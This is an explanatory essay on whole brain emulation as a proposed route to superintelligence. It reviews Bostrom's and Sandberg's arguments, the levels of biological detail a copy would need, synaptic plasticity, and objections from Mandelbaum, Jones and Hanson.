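# Whole brain emulation, single and collective, as a route to machine superintelligence

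## What a brain emulation is and what counts as superintelligence

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of running a mind on a computer. Researchers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, use the scan to build a software model of it, and run the model on hardware large enough to hold it. A faithful model should behave essentially like the original, with the same skills and most of the same memories. The running model is called an emulation or, popularly, an "upload". Nobody has yet emulated a human brain or even a mouse brain.

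Much of the interest in brain emulation comes from outside neuroscience. An emulated person would be a computer program, so whoever ran it could speed it up, copy it or alter it. For that reason, the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts emulation among five possible paths to superintelligence, which means intellects far beyond human ones. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online guide to his book, lists the other four as artificial intelligence, improvements to biological brains, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations.

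Three documents come up often in the debate. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is a technical roadmap that grew out of a two-day expert workshop at Oxford in May 2007. *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (Bostrom, 2014) places emulation within a general argument about how machine minds might overtake human ones. *State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews progress since the roadmap in five species, from a tiny worm to humans, and estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

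### Neurons, synapses and the connectome

Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. A typical neuron collects signals on its dendrites, which are short branching fibres, and sends its own signal along an axon, a fibre that can be very long. When the incoming signals push the voltage across the cell's membrane past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse of about a millisecond that travels down the axon. Spikes look much alike, but their timing and frequency vary.

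An axon passes its signal on at a synapse, the junction between two neurons. At most synapses, the arriving spike releases a chemical that crosses a narrow gap and makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. The size of this effect, called the synaptic strength, differs from synapse to synapse. A neuron with thousands of inputs in effect adds them up moment by moment, each weighted by the strength of its synapse.

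Synapses also grow stronger or weaker depending on the recent activity of the cells on either side of them, and over longer periods neurons grow new connections and prune old ones. These changes, called plasticity, are how a brain learns and remembers. An emulation therefore has to start with the synaptic strengths that a lifetime of experience has produced, and it also needs the rules by which those strengths keep changing. Without the rules, the emulated person might remember their childhood but be unable to learn a new colleague's name.

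A connectome is a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which, and through which synapses. Complete connectomes exist only for small animals such as the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. Even a perfect connectome would not by itself give the strength of each connection. It would also leave out non-neuronal cells and neuromodulators, which are chemicals that change how whole populations of neurons respond. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review of the anatomy, puts the number of non-neuronal cells at 84 billion, about as many as there are neurons. Neuroscientists disagree about how much of this detail a working copy would have to include.

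The usual figure for the human brain is 86 billion neurons, some 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traced the total to a count of four male brains and calculated that so small a sample can only place the average somewhere between 73 and 99 billion. Lent's group later used the same method on five female brains and got an average of 67 billion, though Lent still defends the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). The dispute hardly matters for emulation, because an error of a quarter or a third in the number of neurons changes the size of the job much less than how much detail each neuron needs, which is still unsettled.

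Nobody has counted the synapses in a human brain, but a cautious estimate is over 100 trillion. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) assumed about 5,000 per neuron, which comes to 430 trillion for 86 billion neurons. The ratio is similar in mouse visual cortex, where Zanichelli and colleagues report roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses in one cubic millimetre, or about 4,400 synapses per neuron. Many neurons outside the cortex have far fewer connections, so 430 trillion may be too high for the whole brain.

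### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing. Suppose two programs both reproduce the answers of an old pocket calculator. One, a simulation, uses the modern computer's own arithmetic. The other, an emulation, models the calculator's memory and steps through its original instructions one at a time. On ordinary sums, they give the same answers. But if the calculator had a rounding fault that appeared only in rare cases, the emulation would reproduce the fault even if its programmer didn't know about it, while the simulation would not.

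Sandberg and Bostrom give the distinction a mathematical form. Take a system with an internal state x, which changes from one moment to the next by a rule f under the inputs I, and whose outputs O depend on the state through a function g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own rule F and output function G, simulates the original if its outputs match the original's within a tolerance when both receive the same inputs and start in nearly identical states. To emulate the original, the second system must also follow the same rule, meaning that F is identical to the original's rule f up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

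Taken strictly, that definition is too demanding for a brain. Brain activity is very plausibly chaotic, so tiny initial differences would grow until two copies were doing different things. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own random noise. Such an emulation would do something the original might well have done, even if the original went on to do something else.

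Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the distinction and tie it to a "chosen level of biophysical detail". They define a simulation as matching a brain's outputs without necessarily reproducing their internal causes, and an emulation as matching the outputs by implementing the same internal causes. The level of detail must be specified because every model, including a model of a brain, leaves something out. The calculator program, for example, copies the contents of the memory but ignores the electrons in the circuits.

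A large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, can learn the statistical patterns of one person's diary and convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation of the diarist's brain would contain any physical trace of that memory and could answer from it, or report having no such memory. A few hundred pages of diary are compatible with an enormous number of different brains, so no amount of training on them can single out the brain that wrote them.

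A developer could stop the diary model's fabrications by training it to answer that the diary does not cover the event. That answer would be true of the diary but would still reveal nothing about what the diarist remembers. The example does make human memory look more reliable than it is, since people also invent childhood scenes and sincerely believe in them. A faithful emulation of such a person would have the same false memories as the original, for the same reasons. That result is stranger than a simple report of having no memory, but it illustrates the definition better.

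A model can qualify as an emulation without being accurate. Zanichelli and colleagues use the term "minimal brain emulation" for a model that meets their basic requirements for features such as connectivity, cell types and plasticity, and they treat its accuracy as a separate measurement. They reserve "whole brain" for models that include at least 90 percent of the neurons in the target brain. A model of a typical human brain could therefore leave out more than eight billion neurons and still meet that threshold.

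Sandberg and Bostrom rank the possible levels of success in emulating a brain. At the bottom are an inventory of the brain's parts, a complete scan, and a database that combines the two, none of which is an emulation yet. Next comes a model that produces recognisable brain activity, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. Above that is a model with the full range of human behaviour and learning, then one that keeps most of a particular person's memories and skills. At the top are three achievements that they find hard to define or test: filling a normal human job, being conscious, and being the same person as the original.

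For superintelligence, the levels of emulation that matter are those defined by ability. An emulation that can learn and do skilled work would be enough, and Sandberg and Bostrom think that every level up to filling a human job is possible without any strong assumption about the metaphysics of mind. Whether the emulation is conscious, or is really the person whose brain was scanned, matters a great deal ethically but doesn't determine whether it can do physics. In his book, Bostrom also allows for cruder results, such as a humanlike mind that matches no specific human.

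The book divides the work into three steps: scanning the brain, translating the images into a model, and running the model on hardware. It calls the last step "simulation", an unfortunate name since what runs is supposed to be an emulation.

### Superintelligence and its three forms

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best current human minds across many very general domains. Calculators beat everyone at arithmetic and chess programs beat everyone at chess, but their skills are too narrow to qualify. In a passage from his book quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes machines with such narrow skills from machines with enough general intelligence to replace humans "across the board".

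He distinguishes three forms, whose definitions *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) reproduces:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human intellect does, but faster by several orders of magnitude. At a thousand times human speed, a year of thinking would take less than nine hours.
- A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system.
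- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. The usual comparison is with the gap between humans and other animals, which no amount of extra time would close for the animals.

Emulation lends itself to the speed and collective forms of superintelligence, because one can buy faster hardware and more copies. Quality is harder, since a perfect copy of a human brain is exactly as clever as the human, but Bostrom thinks that any one of the forms could eventually develop the others. *Superintelligence 5*, another instalment of the reading guide, says that the three forms are directly good at different tasks but can all achieve the same things indirectly.

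Bostrom's definitions of superintelligence differ on whether groups can qualify. His 1998 paper defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and excluded companies and the scientific community. He argued that they are not intellects and that they do badly at many things a single person does easily. For example, one cannot hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His 2014 definition allows groups but compares them with any cognitive system that exists today, including groups. A hundred copies of a brilliant physicist would surely outdo one physicist, but to count as a collective superintelligence they would have to far outdo the whole physics profession, and existing groups in many other fields as well.

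*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, gives a more recent and even stricter definition, under which a superintelligence must outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. As a rough benchmark, it should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and do so in a tenth of the time or less. The report allows one superintelligence to consist of millions of running instances, which avoids having to distinguish individuals from groups.

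How capable an emulation would have to be depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence. Ten thousand experts working for ten years put in 100,000 years of labour. By hours alone, a single emulated person would have to run 100,000 times faster than a human to do as much in one year, and would also have to master what ten thousand specialists know. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would be a speed superintelligence in Bostrom's sense but a hundred times too slow to meet the DeepMind marker.

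### What the route depends on

Emulation leads to superintelligence only if several separate claims are true, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

- Can anyone copy a brain well enough? This takes in the scan, the translation of images into a model, and the unsettled matter of which biological details the model can leave out.
- Can the copy run fast? At real time, where one second of brain activity takes one second to compute, an emulation has no advantage of speed over the person it came from. Below real time it is slower than the person.
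- Do many copies add up to a superintelligence? Separate minds have to spend time and attention telling one another what they know, and copies of a human might be stuck with human ways of doing it.
- Would any of this arrive before other machine superintelligence? If artificial intelligence of a more ordinary kind gets there first, emulation might still be worth having, but it would no longer be the route.

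## Bostrom's argument for emulation as a path to superintelligence

Bostrom sets out the case for emulation in chapter 2 of *Superintelligence*, and in chapter 3 he explains what a mind would gain from being software. He doesn't number his premises, but the argument needs five of them:

1. The human brain produces intelligence through its computational elements, mainly neurons and synapses, and the connections between them.
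2. A model of those elements and connections, accurate at a low level, would be intelligent too. Its builders would not need a theory of how thinking works.
3. Scanning, translation and simulation face no barrier in principle.
4. The model succeeds if it can do intellectual work. It need not predict exactly what the original brain would have done.
5. A working emulation gains the advantages of software, such as speed and easy copying.

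If the first four premises are true, somebody could eventually build a machine with roughly human intelligence. The fifth is meant to show that such a machine could become superintelligent. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs about two billion cycles a second. The speed-up would be smaller than that gap, since a computer performs many operations to model a single spike, but an emulation could still run much faster than a brain. Bostrom estimates that an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Its owners could also run as many copies as their hardware allowed, each starting with the original's education.

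Some of the software advantages in chapter 3 apply to digital minds in general but only partly to emulations. Bostrom says that first-generation emulations could not swap memories as files. Emulations would also be awkward to redesign. Experimenters could add neurons to one area of an emulated cortex and observe the effect much more easily than in a living brain, but they would be working largely by trial and error. *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (Sandberg, 2013) presents the method as attractive because it copies intelligence "without necessarily understanding it", but people who don't understand a mind would struggle to improve it.

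The philosopher David Chalmers gives a similar but shorter argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long (within centuries), and that if they do, there will be artificial intelligence of at least human level. He supports the second step by arguing that one can emulate any machine by simulating its microphysics closely enough. Bostrom considers the limiting case, a brain modelled particle by particle with the equations of quantum mechanics, and rejects it because it would take far too much computation. Chalmers's support for the second step therefore shows that emulation is possible only at an impractical level of detail. A practical route to superintelligence needs a much coarser model to be good enough, and physics alone can't establish that.

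Chalmers also answers the best-known philosophical objections. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build artificial systems that use the same processes. This reply defends machine intelligence in general but supports Bostrom's argument less, because a brain made of special quantum hardware might not be possible to copy and speed up like a program. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block object that an emulation might behave intelligently and still have no mind. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so he can set this objection aside, and so can Bostrom, whose test is intellectual work.

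Once machines reach human-level intelligence, Bostrom's argument needs fewer steps than Chalmers's, because Bostrom counts speed as a form of superintelligence. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so on his definitions a human emulation is no more intelligent when it runs a million times faster. He needs a further argument that human-level machines will go on to design more intelligent ones.

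### Trading insight for technology

The procedure in chapter 2 begins after death. Technicians would stabilise the brain, perhaps by vitrification, which turns tissue into a kind of glass. One machine would cut it into thin slices, and many electron microscopes would image the slices in parallel. Software would then trace the neurons through the stack of images, rebuild the network in three dimensions, and attach a mathematical model to each part, drawn from a library of neuron and synapse types. A large computer would run the resulting emulation, which would be connected to a robot or a virtual world.

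Bostrom points to early versions of each required technology to show that nothing rules out emulation in principle. By 2014, microscopes could already resolve single atoms, which is far finer than necessary, but they were much too slow to image a whole brain. Software could follow axons and dendrites from slice to slice, but not reliably. Neuroscientists had reasonable models of many types of neuron. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional tests to guide complex "fidelity" tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, likewise see no fundamental reason why a computer could not run a model that behaves indistinguishably from a particular person's brain. This claim is easy to accept, but it doesn't show that emulation is practical.

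Bostrom argues that the technology needed to emulate a brain depends on how much the builders understand. The worse their scanners and the weaker their computers, the more theory they need in order to replace low-level detail with something more abstract. With superb scanners and abundant computing power, they might succeed by brute force. The same tradeoff applies to copying a pocket calculator. Someone could copy it transistor by transistor without knowing any arithmetic, but someone who could copy only a tenth of the parts would have to know which tenth mattered and what to put in place of the rest.

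Bostrom expects the practical level of detail to lie in between. The model would include individual neurons and their connections, some of the structure of their dendrites, and perhaps a few changing quantities for each synapse. It would track the concentrations of chemical messengers roughly, without following single molecules.

This trade-off weakens the premise that emulation needs no theory. The amount of theory needed depends on how good the equipment is at the time, not just on the brain. Builders who settle for a coarse model also have to find out that it is good enough, which is itself a substantial discovery about brains.

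### How good the copy has to be

Bostrom sets the bar at useful work, and he thinks much of the brain's messy biology is irrelevant to clearing it. He distinguishes three grades of success:

- A high-fidelity emulation has all the knowledge, skills, capacities and values of the original person.
- A distorted emulation can do mostly the same intellectual work, but some of its dispositions are significantly non-human.
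- A generic emulation is more like an infant. It lacks the original's memories and skills but can learn most of what a normal human can learn. It might be distorted as well.

A note to the chapter adds a minimum: the model should be able to express coherent verbal thoughts, or to learn to do so.

Bostrom thinks the first emulation would quite likely be of a lower grade, because engineers usually get things to work imperfectly before they get them to work well. This may not matter much for reaching superintelligence. A generic emulation would need an upbringing, but at a thousand times human speed, twenty years of education would take about a week, and its owners would have to pay for it only once before making copies. The distorted grade is more troubling because it passes a test of intellectual work but might lack the human values that might make people comfortable with an emulated mind.

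### The ladder of animals and the chance of surprise

Researchers would presumably emulate simpler animals before emulating a human. Bostrom describes a sequence that runs from the worm *C. elegans* through the honeybee, the mouse and the rhesus monkey to the human. He argues that after the worm, the brains at each step differ mostly in size, so researchers could move from one to the next by scaling up their scanners and computers.

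The first step, emulating the worm, has proved difficult. The worm has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since the 1980s. In 2014, they still did not know how strong the connections were, or which excite and which inhibit. Bostrom's notes quote David Dalrymple, a doctoral student who in 2011 expected to finish the worm within two or three years and said he would be extremely surprised if the problem were still open in 2020. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still described systematically measuring how each of the worm's neurons responds to its inputs as a proposal.

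There is also reason to doubt that the higher rungs differ mainly in size. In a very small animal, researchers can record the activity of most neurons and adjust the model to match. Zanichelli and colleagues report near-complete recordings in larval zebrafish, though not at the resolution of single spikes. In mice, the largest recordings cover about a million cortical neurons, and they expect coverage of large brains to stay limited for the foreseeable future, even as complete wiring diagrams become feasible. Somewhere between the fish and the mouse, researchers would have to stop measuring what neurons do and start inferring it from their structure, which requires a new method and not just bigger machines.

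Whether the world would see a human brain emulation coming depends on which technology matures last: scanning, computing power or neuron models. If scanning came last, the public would have warning, because improving scanners would allow emulations of a worm, then a bee, a mouse and a monkey. Much the same would happen if computing power came last, since smaller brains need less of it. If the neuron models came last, a computer loaded with a complete human scan might produce something like an epileptic seizure for years, until somebody corrected the last error and the emulation worked. Even insiders might not know the day before how many errors remained.

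Bostrom still thinks emulation is more likely than AI to give clear warning, because it relies more on technology that outsiders can observe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) agrees, and gives scanning resolution and simulation speed as milestones that are easier to measure than the capabilities of AI systems. But these milestones track scanning and computing, and if either were the last technology to mature, there would be warning anyway. In the scenario that worries Bostrom, both milestones would already have been met while the models still failed. A measure of progress in translating scans into working models would be more useful, but Zanichelli and colleagues say that the field has no standardised criteria for judging emulations. Linssen and Koene attempt to supply some by proposing functional tests.

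In September 2014, Katja Grace, who ran the online reading group on Bostrom's book, raised a related puzzle in the comments on *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*. She wrote that technology almost always improves smoothly, but that emulation might be an exception because its builders would in effect be stealing a finished technology from nature. She compared this to picking the lock on nanotechnology that an advanced civilisation keeps nearby. Human lock-picking would improve a little each year but yield no nanotechnology until the lock opened.

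Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, thought the comparison apt "in a way" but too stark, because there are many stages between learning a few useful principles from brains and copying one in detail. Growing knowledge of the brain could make emulations cheaper to run, reproduce particular human abilities, or improve other kinds of AI, all before an emulation became cheap enough to replace a human worker in general. He still guessed that emulation was particularly likely to produce a big jump, and thought a huge one could happen if neuroscience stayed poor while imaging and computing became good enough to copy a brain anyway. But he also concluded, less favorably for Bostrom's path, that if knowledge of the brain becomes useful gradually, it will probably contribute to rapid progress in AI, making emulation itself less likely.

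Grace accepted the continuum but expected a jump along much of it, wherever good copying still accounted for a large part of the result. She revised her picture to many locked boxes, which people could use only with a sufficient combination of lock-picking and understanding of nanotechnology. She could think of no other ability that people try to take from animals by careful replication, and called this "perhaps telling". Another participant cited the Human Genome Project as a milder precedent, because its researchers spent most of their time improving the technology and sequenced the largest share of the genome in the final year.

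I find it useful to separate two things that the exchange runs together, a jump and a surprise.

Emulating simpler animals first might warn people that a jump in machine intelligence was coming without making the jump any smaller. An emulated mouse would be a clear warning but would do almost no intellectual work. If scanning were the last required technology to mature, abundant hardware would already exist, so the first human emulation could run fast and in many copies from the start.

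### Does translation need a breakthrough?

Bostrom states in Chapter 2 that emulation requires no fundamental conceptual or theoretical breakthrough. This could mean only that it needs no theory of cognition, or also that it needs no new theory of neurons.

Sandberg and Bostrom defend the claim about cognition by arguing that knowing why a patch of cortex has its layout is logically separate from knowing what the layout is and how it responds to signals. An emulation needs only the second kind of knowledge: a database of low-level facts and the local rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. This seems right, since a person can photocopy a page without knowing the language it is written in.

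But researchers have to find the local rules. An image of dead tissue shows where a synapse is and how large it is, and they would have to infer its strength and plasticity from that. Zanichelli and colleagues call the inference from structure to function "an unsolved challenge". Electron microscopes capture little of the molecular detail, such as the types of receptor and ion channel, that helps to determine how a synapse or neuron behaves. Recordings from living brains help, but many different settings of a model can often fit the same recording, so researchers also have to switch chosen neurons on or off and watch the effect. *The prospects of whole brain emulation within the next half-century* (Eth, Foust and Whale, 2013) lists tiny probes for collecting data inside living brains as one of the two most uncertain factors in developing whole brain emulation. Bostrom's procedure starts with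 a dead brain and does not include collecting data from living ones.

None of this proves that translation needs a breakthrough. Zanichelli and colleagues propose to find out which details are essential by collecting structural, functional and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish and flies. If a manageable set of visible features predicts how neurons behave, steady work will be enough. If not, neuroscientists will need new theory or new kinds of measurement. Bostrom's own surprise scenario, in which the neuron models fail to work until the last moment, ends in what he calls the "critical breakthrough". The most charitable reading is that he was ruling out the need for a new theory of mind and expected persistent work to solve the modelling of neurons.

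The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues in *Everything and More* (2022) that emulation looks easier than other routes only if the connectome is enough. But neuromodulators can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts or silence an entire circuit, and drugs can bring on sleep or hallucinations, probably without changing the wiring. If such effects matter, builders must understand and upload much more than the connectome. If they had to copy the brain molecule by molecule, the project would be hopeless.

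The economist Robin Hanson replied in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems* that every discussion of emulation he had seen in three decades assumed that some structure inside neurons would matter. He added that more detail simply means more work and a later date. He is right about Bostrom's assumption, since Bostrom says in chapter 2 that knowing which neurons connect is not enough. But "more work" understates the difficulty, because each extra mechanism needs a model of what it does as well as a better scan, and the models, unlike the scans, might need new theory.

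Mandelbaum's second objection concerns motivation. If consciousness depends on the brain's particular biology, an emulation might feel nothing, and a mind that feels nothing might want nothing and so do no work. Hanson answers that an emulation by definition behaves like the original, and that employers have never needed to know whether their workers' motives are real. A former student of Mandelbaum's objected in the comments that Hanson's answer misses the point, because a copy of the connectome alone might behave differently, for instance by being sluggish where the original was energetic. On that reading, the objection concerns behavior rather than consciousness. A sluggish copy fails Bostrom's test of intellectual work, and its builders would have to find what they had left out.

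### Emulation among the five paths

In 2014, Bostrom judged that emulation would not succeed within about fifteen years, because it required several difficult technologies that did not yet exist and would take time to build. He was more confident of this than of any similar claim about AI, since somebody might in principle have the right idea for AI and program it on an ordinary computer. His judgement about emulation looks likely to hold. As of 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method could record even 90 percent of the neurons in any animal at once with every spike resolved.

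Chapter 2 closes by comparing the five paths:

| Path | Could it produce superintelligence? | Timing and role |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Yes | Plausibly first, but the distance is very hard to estimate |
| Whole brain emulation | Very probably, in the end | Some chance of being first, though not soon |
| Biological enhancement | Yes, but only relatively weak forms | Little effect before mid-century; would speed up research on machines |
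| Brain-computer interfaces | Unlikely | Risky surgery for benefits that healthy people can mostly get from ordinary computers |
| Networks and organisations | Perhaps weak forms, in the long run | Gradual gains already under way; mainly a help to the other paths |

Bostrom thinks there is a strong case that whole brain emulation will eventually work, because it requires incremental engineering rather than theoretical breakthroughs. If translating brain scans into a working model needs new theory, emulation loses much of that advantage over AI. Even if emulation progresses quickly, he considers it fairly likely that AI would arrive first, because researchers could use partial knowledge of the brain to build brain-inspired AI before anyone emulated a whole brain.

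Researchers at the time disagreed about emulation as a path. Müller and Bostrom asked several groups which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, allowing more than one answer. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, 46 percent of the participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence chose whole brain emulation, but none of the 100 most-cited authors in AI did. Only 29 of those 100 authors replied, and the organisers had not chosen either group for its knowledge of neuroscience.

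## How much biological detail must be copied

A brain model can be coarse, with a single number for the average activity of a patch of cortex, or fine enough to follow individual molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels of detail, adapted from a list John Fiala introduced at the 2007 workshop. From level 4 on, each level includes everything in the previous one and adds more detail.

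| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | Information and its processing, as in classic AI, with no neurons |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Whole brain areas as units, wired as in any member of the species |
| 3. Population model | Groups of neurons and their average activity |
| 4. Spiking neural network | When neurons fire, and the changing state of their synapses |
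| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels (proteins that let charged atoms through the membrane), currents and voltages |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules in each compartment of a cell |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8. Protein complexes | How proteins join together, and in what state |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where those complexes sit inside the cell |
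| 10. Single molecules | The position and random motion of individual molecules |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

The models in the table are ordered by Bostrom's trade-off between insight and technology. Those at the top need a theory of what each part of the brain computes, while those at the bottom need little theory beyond basic physics but an enormous amount of data and computing.

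An informal poll at the workshop produced a rough consensus on levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more hopeful about high-level models. Two others thought the first emulations might need elements from levels 8 or 9, though mature ones could mostly run at level 4 or 5. This makes sense because early builders won't have the experience to tell which details they can safely drop. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum needed to capture what makes one brain different from another, and that a full account of the chemistry inside neurons would probably take level 6 or finer.

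The poll is weak evidence. Sandberg and Bostrom thank thirteen participants by name, including an economist and a philosopher, and none of them could check their guesses against a working emulation. The range is also wider than it looks, because at level 4 builders need to know how each neuron fires and how its synapses behave, while at level 6 they need to know the chemistry of every compartment of every cell.

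### Scale separation

A model can safely leave out the detail below some level only if that detail affects higher levels through a few quantities the model already tracks. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Computers have it, so an emulated calculator can ignore the electrons in the original's circuits. Lasers have it too, so physicists can predict their light without tracking each atom. Turbulent fluids lack it because small eddies keep disturbing the large ones, and nobody can predict the large flow exactly without simulating the small eddies too.

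Sandberg and Bostrom suggest several places where the brain might have a cut-off. An emulation might use a simple rule for how a synapse affects signals instead of modeling its detailed chemistry, or track concentrations instead of individual molecules. They think it less likely that builders could ignore single neurons and model only minicolumns, small columns of cortical cells. If the brain turned out to have no usable cut-off, they accept that emulation would be infeasible.

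Small disturbances in a brain can grow. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment by Houweling and Brecht in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions. This counts against models that contain only averages over many neurons, but it is little evidence about whether individual molecules matter. Molecules in a cell constantly move at random, and a brain that depended on the exact position of each one could hardly behave consistently from one minute to the next.

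A model can therefore probably ignore details that the brain's own noise scrambles, but noise doesn't scramble all of them. The number of receptors at a synapse, for example, can stay fairly stable for a long time, and a model with the wrong number will produce the same error every time a signal arrives.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

To turn a wiring diagram into a working model, builders would need several other kinds of information, and they may need all of them:

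- Whether each synapse excites or inhibits. The shape of the neuron sometimes gives this away.
- How strong the synapse is. Its size is a clue, but nobody knows how good a clue.
- Which receptors it has. These are the proteins that detect the arriving chemical, and the same chemical can have a quick or a slow effect depending on the receptor.
- Which neuromodulators are present and what they do. Scientists knew of more than 200 in 2008, and Sandberg and Bostrom expected them to find more. Some drift through the fluid between cells and reach synapses that no wire connects to their source. In simulations, dopamine from a single release was detectable up to 20 micrometres away.
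- Where neurons are joined by gap junctions, tiny pores that let current pass directly from one cell to the next.
- What the glia are doing. These non-neuronal cells can excite or inhibit nearby neurons, though they generally work over seconds rather than milliseconds.

Sandberg and Bostrom judged it "very likely" that an emulation would need neuromodulators and ion channels that were undiscovered in 2008, but rated the difficulty of including them as minor. That rating is reasonable if it refers to the software, where another chemical adds a few variables. Measuring what each chemical does to each type of cell is much harder, and elsewhere in the roadmap they call it "a sizeable challenge".

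David Dalrymple, whose forecast for emulating the worm proved far too optimistic, later proposed a plan for emulating humans before 2040, given unlimited funding. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of the plan, he gives a common argument for ignoring most of a cell's contents. People react to events in a fraction of a second, so individual neurons must respond even faster. In that time, chemicals can't diffuse much further than across a synapse, so the rest of the signalling must be electrical. Because voltage differences exist only across membranes, the processing behind a quick reaction must happen in membranes and synapses, and an emulation can leave out things like gene regulation.

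Dalrymple adds that copying the shape of the membranes is not enough, because much of their function depends on the proteins embedded in them. He expects at least dozens of these proteins to matter, and gives them about a 70 percent chance of being an obstacle to his plan, compared with 30 percent for glia. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has suggested that the task may be easier because the brain could have only a few hundred types of neuron, each recognisable by its shape. Dalrymple doubts this because learning changes the receptors at particular synapses, so two neurons of the same type would still differ. Most research places memory at the synapse, although *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) found that conclusive proof was still missing.

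The argument from speed also applies only to immediate behavior. Chemistry that is too slow to play a part in catching a ball still helps determine how well the person catches next week.

### Four timescales and the frozen emulation

Brains change at several speeds, and a model can be right about the fast changes and wrong about the slow ones.

- Signalling between neurons takes milliseconds.
- Short-term plasticity lasts from tens of milliseconds to seconds or so. A synapse that has just been busy releases more or less of its chemical for a while. Modellers can usually capture this with one to three extra variables per synapse.
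- Long-term plasticity changes the strength of synapses over minutes to hours, and the changes can last.
- Rewiring takes days or longer. The small spines on dendrites where many synapses sit can appear or vanish within hours to days, although most stay put for months.

An emulation that reproduced the brain's signalling correctly but fixed every synapse at the strength it had when scanned might behave quite normally for seconds or minutes. It would have the original's vocabulary and old memories, and its ongoing neural activity could keep a question in mind long enough to answer it. But it could not form lasting memories, so it would lose both the question and the answer once that activity faded.

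The closest human case to a frozen emulation is Henry Molaison. Surgery in 1953 removed most of his hippocampus, a structure needed to form new memories. Afterward he could hold a conversation but forgot it within minutes. Unlike a frozen emulation, he could still improve at new physical skills with practice.

A frozen emulation might briefly meet Bostrom's minimum standard, since it could express a coherent thought. It would fail his test of intellectual work, because writing a thesis or solving a hard problem requires building on what one worked out the day before. The generic emulation that Bostrom describes starts without an adult's skills and, if frozen, couldn't be educated to acquire them.

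An emulation with fixed connection strengths could keep notes, but they would help it less than they help a chatbot. Chatbots also run with fixed connection strengths, and they do useful work by rereading a record of what they have done so far, but a language model can take in hundreds of thousands of words at once. A person can hold only a handful of new items in mind, so an emulated physicist who could not form new long-term memories would have to relearn the project from the notes every few minutes and would forget the first page before reaching the last.

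Builders of an emulation need the rules of long-term plasticity, which are much harder to observe than signalling. A scan that destroys the tissue captures each synapse only once, so it can't show how that synapse would have changed the next day. This is true whether or not the emulation is conscious, because the argument is about what it can do.

### Jones's objection

In *Your mind will not be uploaded*, the physicist Richard Jones argues that a faithful model of the brain would have to go down to the molecules, which would put emulation out of reach. He contrasts the brain with a mobile phone's processor. No two processors are identical at the atomic scale, yet engineers can predict what each will calculate because they designed its parts to switch cleanly between states despite small physical differences. Nobody designed the brain, so Jones sees no reason to expect a similar "digital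 abstraction layer" in it. The brain also keeps physically rebuilding itself in response to the information it processes.

Jones then argues that the basic unit of biological information processing is the molecule. Ion channels open and close by changing shape, receptors change shape when a chemical binds to them, and long chains of such changes strengthen or weaken synapses. A single protein can act as a logic gate, producing one chemical only when another is present. An amoeba has no neurons but navigates using such molecular circuits, and neurons inherited the same machinery. Jones concludes that a true simulation must run at the molecular scale, and that no foreseeable computer could run it. He is certain that nobody alive today will be uploaded. He suggests much more tentatively that quantum randomness in the forces between molecules might make uploading impossible in principle.

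Hanson answers in *Reply to Jones on Ems* that evolution also produces modules and simplifications, such as organs. Bones and lungs are made of molecules too, yet engineers have built working replacements for many body parts without simulating them molecule by molecule. His earlier post, *Signal Mappers Decouple*, argues more generally that a system that processes signals must protect them from its other physical processes in order to work. He was responding to the writer Tim Lee, who had compared the brain to the weather, where small errors in a model grow until the forecast is useless. Hanson replied that the weather, unlike the brain, was never selected to process signals. His favourite evidence is that 200,000 people already had artificial ears.

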